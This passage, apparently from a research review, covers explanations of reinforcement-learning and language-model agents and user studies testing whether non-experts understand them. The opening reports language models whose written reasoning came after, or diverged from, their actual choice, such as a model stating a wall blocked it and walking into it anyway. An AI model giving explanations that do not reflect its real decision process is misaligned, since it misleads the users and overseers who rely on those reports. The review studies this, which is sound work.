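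Reasoning also changed what the model did. The original model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and turning on reasoning reduced this to 23%. Turning on reasoning to find out why the version without reasoning acted would therefore explain a different policy.

Mendi and Bent trained probes on the model's internal activity to find out when the decision formed. Before the reasoning model reasoned, the probes predicted its decision with a score of 0.664 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.631 from the conversation's text alone. After the reasoning, the score was 0.976. For the version trained to answer directly, the score was already 0.997 before the answer. This suggests that the reasoning model had not simply decided in advance and then written a justification.

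Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format. Compared with the filler, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had a real but modest effect. Rewarding the model in training when its decisions depended on its reasoning did not increase the content's effect. The reward had no filler control, so the model could earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content.

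In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 decisions by the language model gpt-oss-20b in a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the difference in value, according to these estimates, between the best action and the one the model chose. The gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after reasoning, although the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning than before.

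These figures depend on a weak estimate of the model's values. With four possible actions, the estimated values predicted 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, so part of the gap may reflect errors in the estimate. Three individual failures are clearer evidence. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. An explanation based on that report would tell the user something true that did not guide the action.

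Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose an action. In the median case, its preferred action stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the text later announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens (short pieces of text) earlier. Much of the written reasoning therefore came after the choice. The probes in Mendi and Bent's study suggest a later commitment, but the studies used different models, tasks and methods.

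The text could still change the action. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where its eventual action had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. Editing the model's internal activity was much less effective than in Sokoban. Adding a signal for a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random signal did. The researchers tried only some possible edits, so the model may still use that information in ways they did not test.

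Suppose a robot controlled by a language model writes "the stairs are wet, so I will take the long route". A program can replace the words about the stairs with neutral text of the same length in one test, and with a statement that the stairs are dry in another. If the robot still takes the long route in both tests, the written reason probably did not determine its choice.

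## Testing whether non-experts understand the agent

An accurate explanation can still fail to help its reader. Researchers test whether it helps by showing people an agent and an explanation, then asking them a question with a correct answer.

Many studies only ask people to rate the explanation, without testing whether they understand the agent. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that ratings measure what users think of an explanation, not whether it works for its purpose. They recommend tasks such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying its goal, or working out what would have to change for it to act differently.

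Researchers have used tasks like these to test three of the methods from earlier sections. People who read Experiential Explanations, which use influence predictors, had to predict what an agent would do. People who watched COViz's paired futures had to work out what an agent valued, and people who saw pictures from a reverse world model had to work out why an agent had failed.

### Predicting the agent's route

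Alabdulkarim and colleagues recruited 81 people aged 21 to 71 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The study took about ten minutes and paid $3.75. Each participant saw three maps in turn. On each map, an agent could go up or down past coloured shapes to reach a green square. Some shapes were dangerous, but the participants did not know which. They predicted the agent's direction, then saw the correct answer and, in three of the four groups, an explanation.

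The researchers set up the first map so that every participant's prediction would be wrong and everyone would have something to learn. The survey chose which shapes were dangerous only after the participant had predicted a direction. Those shapes stayed dangerous on the other two maps, and only the predictions for those two counted. Someone who guessed would get both right 25% of the time.

| Group | What the participants saw | Second map | Third map | Both maps |
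|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | A sentence naming the dangerous objects on the other route | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% (18 of 21) |
| Q-values | The average Q-value along each route, such as 9.85 and 9.69 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% (14 of 21) |
| Heatmap | The agent's highest Q-value at every position, shown as colours | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% (12 of 19) |
| No explanation | Only the correct answer | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% (11 of 20) |

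Only the difference between Experiential Explanations and no explanation was statistically significant (p < 0.05, χ² = 4.40), and one more wrong answer among the 21 would probably have made it non-significant. The group without explanations also did much better than guessing, so many people worked out the danger just from seeing where the agent went.

The comparison favoured Experiential Explanations in that they named the dangerous shape participants needed to identify, for example as "dangerous blue obstacles". The Q-value group saw two almost equal numbers and had to find the reason on the map. The result is good evidence that naming the danger helps, but weaker evidence for influence predictors in particular, because a sentence based on reward decomposition could have named the same shape and the study did not include one.

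What participants wrote about their predictions supports this reading. In the Experiential group, 71% reasoned in terms of objects and rewards, the kinds of information their explanations contained. Only 28% of the Q-value group and 21% of the heatmap group used the kinds of information in their explanations. Participants without an explanation mostly referred to what the agent had done before.

The participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Experiential Explanations had the highest average on every question except the one about trust. These differences were significant:

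| Rating | Experiential | Q-values | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 4.38 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Satisfying | 3.71 | No significant difference | 2.63 |
| Complete | 3.62 | No significant difference | 2.42 |

In written comments, 81% of the Experiential group described the explanations as useful, compared with 48% of the Q-value group and 32% of the heatmap group. One person in the Experiential group still asked what made the purple circles safer than the blue squares. The explanation had shown which objects to avoid but not what they did to the agent.

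### Predicting the agent in a disguised game

The same researchers ran a second study in Crafter, the game similar to Minecraft, with 96 people aged 18 to 82. It took about 12 minutes and paid $2.50. The agent's goal was to collect a diamond. Because many people know Minecraft, the researchers swapped the pictures so that trees looked like rocks, zombies like ducks, and the diamond like an electric torch.

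Each participant saw one decision and predicted which of two options the agent would choose. One group then read an Experiential Explanation, which listed the main influences after each option. A second group saw the agent's value for each option, such as 6.99 and 5.59, and the third saw only the correct answer. All three groups then answered a question about a later decision, either what the agent would do next or what it would avoid.

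| Group | Correct before any explanation | Correct on the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 40.6% (13 of 32) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |
| Agent's values | 28.1% (9 of 32) | 28.1% (9 of 32) |
| No explanation | 37.5% (12 of 32) | 34.4% (11 of 32) |

The difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.05, χ² = 13.33). Guessing would give 50% on the first question, so all three groups started below chance, perhaps because the disguised pictures misled them. The researchers give no chance level for the later question, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the 71.9% itself.

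Participants also ranked the factors behind the first decision by importance to the agent. The average squared error was 1.19 with Experiential Explanations, 3.09 with the agent's values and 3.63 with no explanation, again a significant difference. If there were three factors, random rankings would have an average error of 4, so the other two groups did little better than guessing.

The correct answers in both tasks came from the influence predictors, so these results are less impressive than they look. In the ordering task, people had already read an explanation of the same decision that listed the strongest influences, so they could do well from memory. In the prediction task, the correct option was the one linked to the strongest influence. But the predictors' combined values matched the agent's action only 73% of the time in Crafter, so learning the influences is not quite the same as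 learning what the agent does. The grid-world study avoids this problem because its correct answer was the agent's own route.

Thirteen people in the Experiential group got both the prediction and the order right, and nobody in the other groups did. But one person who answered everything correctly wrote that they did not know the agent's goal and that its motivation made no sense. Other participants made up motives for the agent, such as wanting a pet lizard. A person can evidently learn to predict an agent without understanding its goal.

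The ratings differed significantly on only one question, whether the explanation had enough detail. The researchers report that Experiential Explanations did better on this question, but give them an average of 3.33, compared with 4.06 for the agent's values. Those averages fit the researchers' conclusion only if a lower number meant stronger agreement.

### Ranking what the agent values

For the COViz studies, Amitai and colleagues trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway. All three lost 3 points for a collision, but they earned different rewards for other things:

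| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Participants saw four moments from each agent's driving, with an explanation of each moment. They then compared the rewards in pairs, for example by judging whether the agent gave more weight to speed or to changing lanes. They could look back at the explanations while they answered.

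The test used three kinds of explanation. The outcome videos, made with COViz, showed the agent's car and a red rectangle that took the alternative path. The reward bars showed how much each kind of reward contributed to the chosen action's Q-value. The combined version showed the video along with bars for both the chosen and the alternative action.

The researchers recruited English speakers aged 18 to 55 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. On average, participants rated their own knowledge of AI as low. They received $3, plus 30 cents for each agent whose preferences they identified correctly. The researchers excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, which left 115 of 147 in one study and 49 of 50 in the other.

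In the larger study, each person saw only one kind of explanation, and a control group saw videos of the agent driving without any alternative. In the smaller study, each person saw all three kinds, with a different agent for each.

| Explanation | Correct comparisons, separate groups | Correct comparisons, same people |
|---|---|---|
| Driving videos only | 31% (27 people) | Not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% (30 people) | 40% |
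| Reward bars | 45% (31 people) | 48% |
| Outcome videos and reward bars | 64% (27 people) | 63% |

In both studies, people did significantly better with outcome videos and reward bars together than with either alone (p < 0.001 each time). Videos and bars did not differ significantly (p = 0.22 with separate groups and p = 0.064 with the same people). In the study with separate groups, each person made nine comparisons, and the combination raised the average from about four correct answers to nearly six.

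In the smaller study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice could have improved their scores on it. The larger study did not have this problem and produced almost the same figures. Together, the studies are good evidence that people learn more about an agent's preferences from seeing both what would happen and which rewards the agent expects.

It is less clear whether either explanation helps much alone. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), an earlier account of the method, describes three possible answers to each comparison: the agent prefers one reward, prefers the other, or is indifferent. Random guessing would therefore give 33%. But none of the three agents was indifferent between any two rewards, so a person who never chose that answer would get 50% by guessing. With either explanation alone, people scored above 33% but below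 50%. Amitai and colleagues conclude that both explanations beat guessing, but this is true only for the 33% figure. With the two explanations combined, people scored above both figures.

The biggest improvement was for Agent 1, whose largest reward was for driving in the right-hand lane. It had to change lanes to get there, so a video of it moving right could suggest that it preferred either changing lanes or being in the right-hand lane. The bars help viewers tell these preferences apart, while the video shows the behaviour that the numbers refer to.

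The choice of moments also mattered. The researchers repeated the study with moments sampled from the agents' ordinary driving. All the explanations helped to a similar degree when these moments were informative, but only the combination did better than chance when they were not.

The correct answers came from the rewards the designers had set, but an agent's behaviour may not follow the order of those rewards. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a Pacman agent that concentrated on normal pills, worth 1 point each, because there were so many, even though a ghost was worth at least 20. The researchers therefore watched each Pacman agent play several full games before deciding what it preferred. In the highway studies, a participant who read an agent's driving correctly could have lost marks if the driving did not match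 the rewards. The bars could also have misled people, because they came from HRA, the method that can add up parts of incompatible plans.

People's opinions of the explanations did not follow their scores:

| Explanation | Satisfaction out of 7, separate groups / same people | Confidence out of 5, separate groups / same people |
|---|---|---|
| Driving videos only | 5.40 / not tested | Not reported |
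| Outcome videos | 4.90 / 5.16 | 4.04 / 3.93 |
| Reward bars | 5.06 / 5.06 | 3.80 / 4.02 |
| Both | 5.29 / 5.04 | 4.03 / 3.83 |

None of these differences was significant. When the 49 people who had seen all three kinds ranked them, 28 put the outcome videos first and 26 put the combination last, although it had produced the best answers. One of them found the combination too confusing.

### Naming the agent's goal

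Participants can try to name the agent's overall goal instead of comparing rewards in pairs. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, and each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right on average.

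| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| A forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations about the future ranked highest, which supports the idea that people need to see what an action leads to. But neither compared the agent's action with an alternative, so the study does not test contrastive explanations.

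Much of the reward forecast's score came from one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign, and 50.5% did. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. With reward explanations in general, people can read a predicted reward correctly without knowing what the agent will do to obtain it.

The scores also reflect what people expected before they saw any explanation. When shown a description of the next action, 46.5% correctly identified the agent that was trying to survive. But across all the agents' goals, people answered "survive" 144 times out of 400, or 36%. If they had ignored the description and answered "survive" at that rate, they would still have got 36% of the questions about the surviving agent right.

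Even with the training videos, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. People most often confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. For example, an agent that eats energy pills will also eat many dots on the way.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh and colleagues tested their reverse world model on 70 people aged 19 to 73, again recruited through Prolific. The study took about 21 minutes and paid $12 an hour, plus a $0.50 bonus. Participants imagined they had to find out why a robot had failed to make coffee properly. The recipes included odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answer from ordinary knowledge of coffee.

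Each participant watched videos of four failures in random order. Each video came with four snapshots of what the agent had seen, one from the moment it went wrong and three from random moments. Thirty-seven participants also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the agent had expected to see. The other 33 saw only the videos and snapshots.

Participants answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so a random guess would be correct 6.25% of the time.

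| What the researchers did | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an object that the recipe did not need | 27.0% (10 of 37) | 3.0% (1 of 33) | 0.0057 |
| Moved an object that it needed | 86.5% (32 of 37) | 33.3% (11 of 33) | 0.00001 |
| Blocked the way to an object that it needed | 62.2% (23 of 37) | 27.3% (9 of 33) | 0.0034 |
| Removed an object that it needed | 83.8% (31 of 37) | 42.4% (14 of 33) | 0.0003 |
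| All four together | 64.9% (96 of 148) | 26.5% (35 of 132) | Below 0.00001 |

Each person answered four times, so the totals are shares of answers, not of people. One person's answers are likely to be related, so the p-value for the total is too low. The four separate tests do not have this problem, and all are significant.

The hardest failure to identify was one caused by a missing object that the recipe didn't need. People can guess that a robot won't be able to make coffee without a stove, but it is much harder to guess that a missing object will make the robot fail when the recipe doesn't call for it. Only one of 33 people found this cause without the pictures, compared with ten of 37 with them. The pictures clearly helped, but most people still missed the cause. Explanations are particularly valuable in such cases because an agent may have learned to rely on something a person would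 consider irrelevant, such as the handrail beside a flight of stairs.

After the four failures, participants answered questions about satisfaction, trust and mental workload. The group with generated pictures reported higher satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), higher trust (p ≈ 0.03) and lower workload (p ≈ 0.0001). They took an average of 3.55 minutes per failure, not significantly different from the other group's 3.68 minutes.

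### The missing comparison

The control group in the coffee study received no alternative explanation, so the study shows that the generated pictures are better than nothing, but not that they are better than another kind of help. The grid-world study suggests how much the choice of comparison group could matter. There, the group given Experiential Explanations led the group without explanations by 31 percentage points but the Q-value group by only 19, and the smaller gap was not significant.

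A screenshot of the original kitchen would have been a simple baseline for comparison. Singh and colleagues needed agents that would fail in a simple environment, so they deliberately overfitted each agent to its fixed kitchen so that a small change could make it fail. Such an agent expects to see roughly what the kitchen used to look like, so an old screenshot would probably have revealed the change without any world model.

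Generated pictures would have an advantage over screenshots if the agent had trained in many kitchens, because no single screenshot could show what it expected. But a reverse world model would then have no familiar layout to fill in, so its pictures might be worse. The study cannot show which effect would be larger.

Gyevnar and Towers warn that a counterfactual explanation often gives away the answer if participants are asked what would have to change. The pictures in the coffee study did contain the answer, although participants still had to pick the relevant snapshot, spot the difference and describe it. Their score measures how well they could read the pictures, but not whether they could have worked out the cause of another failure without a picture.

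### How the tasks differ

The percentages from these studies are not comparable with one another. Getting 86% right is less remarkable if guessing gives 25% than if it gives 6.25%, and each task leaves a different way to succeed without understanding the agent's choice:

| Task | What determines the correct answer | Score from guessing | How a person could succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
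| Predict two routes in the grid world | The agent's own route | 25% | Remember which shape to avoid |
| Predict a decision in Crafter | The strongest influence | Not reported | Remember the explanation's list |
| Compare pairs of driving rewards | The rewards set by the designers | 33% or 50% | Read the taller bar |
| Find what went wrong with the coffee | The researchers' own change | 6.25% | Spot the difference between two pictures |

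The coffee study's correct answers are the most certain, because the researchers caused each failure themselves. Predictions are also easy to check, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that they can be easy to guess, and that a single action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. Asking people to identify the agent's goal tests their understanding of its long-term behaviour more directly, but researchers must train several agents with clearly different rewards.

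People can understand one thing about the robot at the junction without understanding another. Someone who has seen it take the long route ten times can predict the eleventh trip without knowing that the stairs exist. Someone who knows that it puts avoiding falls before saving two steps still cannot say what it will do if a mat reduces the risk of a fall from 20% to 12%. The robot would still take the long route, because the short route would be worth 6.05 and the long route 6.56. Someone who correctly blames the wet floor might put down that mat and be surprised when the robot doesn't change its route, because they don't know that the risk has to fall below 9%.

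### Unfamiliar situations and control

None of the studies of the three methods gave people a demanding test in a new situation. The grid-world participants saw new maps, but with the same two directions to choose from and the same dangerous shapes. In Crafter, the later decision came from the same world. The highway participants could look at the explanations while they answered, and the coffee participants were shown new pictures for every failure.

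A harder test would remove the explanation and change the danger. For example, a person could learn about the robot from the wet stairs, then predict its route in a building with an icy courtyard. In the closest study so far, by Frost and colleagues, even people who had seen an agent in varied situations did little better than guessing when they predicted its behaviour from an unfamiliar room.

The studies did not test control either, since no participant changed an agent's surroundings and then watched what the agent did. The coffee task comes closest, because an agent that worked well in its original kitchen should work again if somebody undoes the change. However, a person who wants the robot at the junction to use the stairs has no earlier working setup to restore.

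In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people influenced an agent in a grid world by giving it feedback, then compared its policy before and after the update and judged whether the update had helped. They judged significantly better when they saw demonstrations chosen to highlight the differences between the two policies. This result is encouraging for contrastive explanations, but the participants influenced the agent through retraining, which a non-expert user usually cannot do. The study also tested whether they could recognise an improvement, not whether they could bring one about.

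Gyevnar and Towers propose separate measures for people who work alongside an agent: how well the person and agent complete a task together, how often they get in each other's way, and how long they take. They note that a pair can also score well without any explanation, so a control group is essential here too.

Researchers could ask people to get the robot to take the short route safely at the junction by choosing whether to dry the floor, fit a barrier or put boxes in the long corridor. They would then run the robot and record its route and any falls. If they recorded only the route, the boxes would count as a success, even though they would send the robot past the stairs without making the stairs any safer. One group could read an explanation of the robot's choice, another could read a rival explanation, and a third could try each change and watch what happened. The third group matters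 because people may learn to control a robot as well by experimenting as by reading an explanation, at least in a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

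## What ratings, trust and reliance show

A person can like an explanation and still form a false belief about the agent. For example, the robot might still avoid the stairs after someone has fitted a ramp. Many people would probably give the explanation "it avoids the stairs because they are dangerous" a high rating, because it is short, clear and plausible. But the ramp has removed the danger, and a person who believes the explanation has no reason to report a fault. The accurate explanation, that the robot never learned about the ramp, makes the robot look worse and might get a lower rating.

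*XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automatic tests for explanations, similarly warns that relying too heavily on human evaluation can shift attention to how persuasive an explanation is. Ratings still matter because few people will use an explanation they find confusing.

### Surveys of what people prefer

Van der Waa and colleagues, whose method turns a user's question into a foil policy, showed 82 people pairs of example explanations about an agent in a grid with traps and a monster. Participants picked the explanation in each pair that helped them more to understand the agent, and afterwards said which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations of the agent's policy to explanations of a single action, and they wanted plenty of information.

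This fits the finding that forcing a single step often shows too little of a foil. But the researchers point out that the best next action in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. Some examples contrasted the agent's choice with the second-best one and others listed all the consequences, but the researchers don't report which kind people preferred.

An and colleagues also evaluated their 2024 logic-based explainer for dispatchers in a survey of 82 people. Participants saw five vehicle-routing problems, each with the planner's decision and three explanations of it: the explainer's text answers, a map like those dispatchers already use, and a picture of the search tree. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether they understood it, whether it was satisfying, whether it seemed complete, and whether it helped them assess the planner's reliability.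 The text answers were rated highest on all four. Their lead was larger among the 40% of participants who knew nothing about tree search, which is encouraging for an explainer aimed at dispatchers.

Ratings improved most on reliability, where they are least informative. A dispatcher could strongly agree that the misleading answer about a 23-minute delay helps to judge the planner and still overestimate the average delay tenfold. One participant praised an answer because "it clearly explains that vehicle 3 should be taken over vehicle 1". The survey didn't test whether that person would have noticed if vehicle 3 had been a bad choice.

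People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal and rated their confidence in each answer. More confident answers were more often right when people saw videos from the agent's training, but more often wrong when they saw descriptions of its next action. For all four kinds of explanation, accuracy did not correlate with people's ratings of how easy the task was or how well they understood the explanation. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

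### Contrast costs the reader some effort

Many methods in this field assume that people find contrastive explanations easier. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested one version of this assumption. Participants used a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to predict which of five actions an agent would take at a marked position in a 20-by-20 maze.

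A complete tree gave the agent's action at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent acted differently from a player called Alice, and otherwise read "same as Alice". Participants had first memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if something was in the way. Halfway through, 98% of them could still apply it correctly.

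Each person used both kinds of tree, in all four combinations of small (4 or 5 endpoints) and large (9 or 10).

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster | Significantly easier, by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither | Neither |
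| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | Neither |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and the contrastive tree never did significantly better on any measure, even when it was half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that remembering Alice's rule took extra effort, and that contrast might help more when a complete explanation is too big to follow. They excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can learn to read a decision tree quickly.

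The study compared two ways of writing down a policy, not two futures, so it isn't direct evidence against showing what would have happened on the short route. It does suggest that an explanation should show the foil so that the reader doesn't have to remember it. A video of both routes would do this, whereas "safer than the route you suggested" leaves the reader to reconstruct the suggested route.

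### When higher trust is a bad result

In the study of robots that failed to make coffee, people who saw the reverse world model's pictures reported higher trust than people who didn't. This is a good result if they trusted the pictures more as a tool for finding faults, but a bad one if they trusted the robots more to make coffee, since every robot they watched had failed.

Average trust can't show whether an explanation works. Suppose people decide whether to let each of two robots travel alone. One robot avoids wet stairs and the other drives straight over them. Without an explanation, half the people would trust each robot.

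| | Trust the careful robot | Trust the careless robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Explanation A raises trust by 30 points but doesn't help people tell which robot is safe. Explanation B is far more useful, even though it leaves average trust unchanged. Both explanations would score the same in a study that included only good agents.

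Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do, such as letting a robot proceed or accepting its answer. Overreliance means accepting an answer more readily than is justified. Researchers can observe reliance directly, so it is a better test than asking people about their trust.

### Noticing that an update made the agent worse

*Assessing Policy Updates* is useful here because some of its agents got worse. It analysed results from 280 people who watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board. In each of five rounds, participants corrected actions they disagreed with. The program then "updated" the agent by switching it to whichever policy, from a set trained in advance, agreed best with all their corrections so far.

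The researchers told participants that updates could help or harm. Three groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep:

- One group saw both policies on the board where they had just given feedback.
- Another saw them on a random board.
- The contrast group saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

A control group saw no comparison, and the program adopted every update for them. Averaged over 18 boards, 65% of those updates were improvements.

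The contrast group made the best choices overall, and its advantage was largest when the new policy was worse on average. In those cases, it chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the feedback board. Some of the feedback-board group's mistakes may have been reasonable, because a policy can improve on one board and get worse on the others. When the update had improved play on the feedback board, people who saw that board recognised this more often (89.8% compared with 77.7%).

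At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. The contrast group chose the agent most often, although the difference was significant only against the random-board group. It was also the only group in which people who relied on the agent had significantly better agents than people who didn't. This second result is more telling, because an explanation should lead people to trust good agents more than bad ones.

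Satisfaction ratings did not reflect any of this. They averaged 4.98 for the feedback board, 4.90 for the contrast board and 4.61 for a random board, with no significant differences. People who saw the feedback board were more likely to say it helped them see the effect of their feedback, although they were worse at spotting harmful updates.

The method has a weakness that the experiment did not explore. The largest difference between two policies may favor one policy while the average difference favors the other. If an update made the robot slightly faster in 17 buildings and made it fall in one, the program would show the fall. A cautious person might be glad of that but would learn little about the other buildings. The program also needs the value the user places on each outcome as an input, and the researchers had fixed these values in advance.

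### Paths that the agent did not take

Agents built on language models raise a related problem because they often have to fill gaps in a request. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher confirms the price on the website but has to pay a surcharge on arrival. Checking the agent's steps was not enough because the agent never showed that there was another option.

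Their solution is to show alternative paths after the agent has finished. They tested it using a data-analysis agent called DataVoyager and 48 people who knew some statistics. The test used two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and the other about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. For each, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, whose results ranged from negative to positive.

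Each participant answered two questions. For each one, they marked the answer they thought most likely and how uncertain they were, saw one or more analyses, and then marked their beliefs again. They saw a single analysis for one question, always the one with the lowest or highest result, and a chart of several for the other. Half of the charts showed all nine analyses, and the rest showed only the lowest, middle and highest results.

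The researchers measured overreliance by the weight of advice:

weight = (final belief − first belief) / (displayed result − first belief)

A person who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 4 has given it a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely. The table gives standardised effects, so a negative number means the measure fell when people saw more paths.

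| Measure | Several paths instead of one | Nine paths instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.63 | −0.20 |
| Distance of final belief from the middle result | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| Width of the range that people thought plausible | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Time spent | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Mental effort due to the task's complexity | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Mental effort due to the presentation | 0.31 | 0.08 |
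| Mental effort that helps learning | 0.17 | −0.14 |

Seeing several paths lowered the weight of an extreme result by 0.28 on average, with a 99.9% probability that the true effect was a reduction. People also took more than two minutes longer and found the task harder. Their uncertainty hardly changed, which is surprising because the results they saw contradicted one another.

Going from three paths to nine brought smaller changes. Only 24 people saw each version, and every interval for this comparison includes zero, so the study can't show whether six more paths help a little or not at all. Three paths are easier to read, but they don't save computing time if the program has to run all nine to find the lowest, middle and highest.

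The study's design probably exaggerates how much the charts would help in everyday use. The single analysis was always an extreme one, while both charts included the middle result. If an agent's only answer had been the middle one, people would have ended up close to it without a chart. There was also no correct answer, so moving towards the middle counts as less overreliance but doesn't prove greater accuracy.

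The most relevant finding for explaining a robot may be that few people suggested a specific alternative without help. Asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative analysis, and ten more had only a general idea, such as trying a different model. One said it was hard to think of suitable methods. If people rarely come up with alternatives themselves, a program that relies on the user to name a foil will often not get one.

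Two-thirds of the participants preferred the chart, but they used it differently. Some became less certain, some settled on the middle result, and some looked for the one "correct" analysis. One person chose the analysis closest to their existing beliefs, which is easy to do when a display shows alternatives.

### How many people a study needs

A small study can easily fail to show that an explanation is useful. In the grid-world experiment by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, which had 21 people in each group, the difference between 86% correct with Experiential Explanations and 67% with Q-values was not statistically significant.

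The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, tested at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.86 and 0.67, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.120 + 0.221) / 0.036 ≈ 75

With 21 people per group, a study would detect a real difference of this size only about 32% of the time. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from about −6 to +44 percentage points, so the result is consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a large advantage.

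Small studies can also mislead when they find a significant difference. With 21 people per group, the observed difference has to be about 25 points to reach significance. If the true difference is 19 points, every significant result will overstate it.

Halving the difference, to 86% against 76.5%, more than triples the number of people needed, to about 260 per group. Researchers can recruit fewer people if each person tries both explanations, as Narayanan and colleagues did, but they must then use different questions for each explanation and vary the order.

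More answers from the same people add less evidence than their number suggests. If five answers from one person have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 2.3 independent answers. *Assessing Policy Updates* must have counted rounds separately, because its test statistics are too large for a comparison of one score per person. That makes some of its p-values too low, although the gap between 72.7% and 42.0% is large.

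### Simulated users

Recruiting 150 people costs money, so some researchers replace them with a model. Wehner and colleagues did this for pairs of trajectories that explain a learned reward function. They described each trajectory by 46 features, such as the average distance from an object, and trained a neural network on 800 pairs to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference between the two. They then compared its predictions with the true rewards of trajectories not used in training.

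The correlation was at most 0.60. The network learned more from explanations chosen by a tree search than from those chosen by the simpler Deviate and Continue method, and it learned much less from random pairs. This is a fair test of whether the explanations contain usable information, and it can weed out bad ones with little effort. But people won't read 800 explanations to understand a robot. The network could also weigh dozens of features at once, so it gained little from short explanations, which people may need. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the explanations inform humans.

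Language models seem closer to human readers, but they bring too much knowledge of their own. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as the profession a classifier would assign to a biography. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. They made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and adding explanations changed little.

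Hiding the category names created another problem, because the best "explanation" was then one that revealed which hidden label stood for which category without describing how the classifier worked. A test with the robot could have both problems. A language model can guess that a robot avoids wet stairs without reading the explanation, and "the robot will turn left" would get a perfect score for predicting the turn without giving a reason for it. Poché and colleagues used models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

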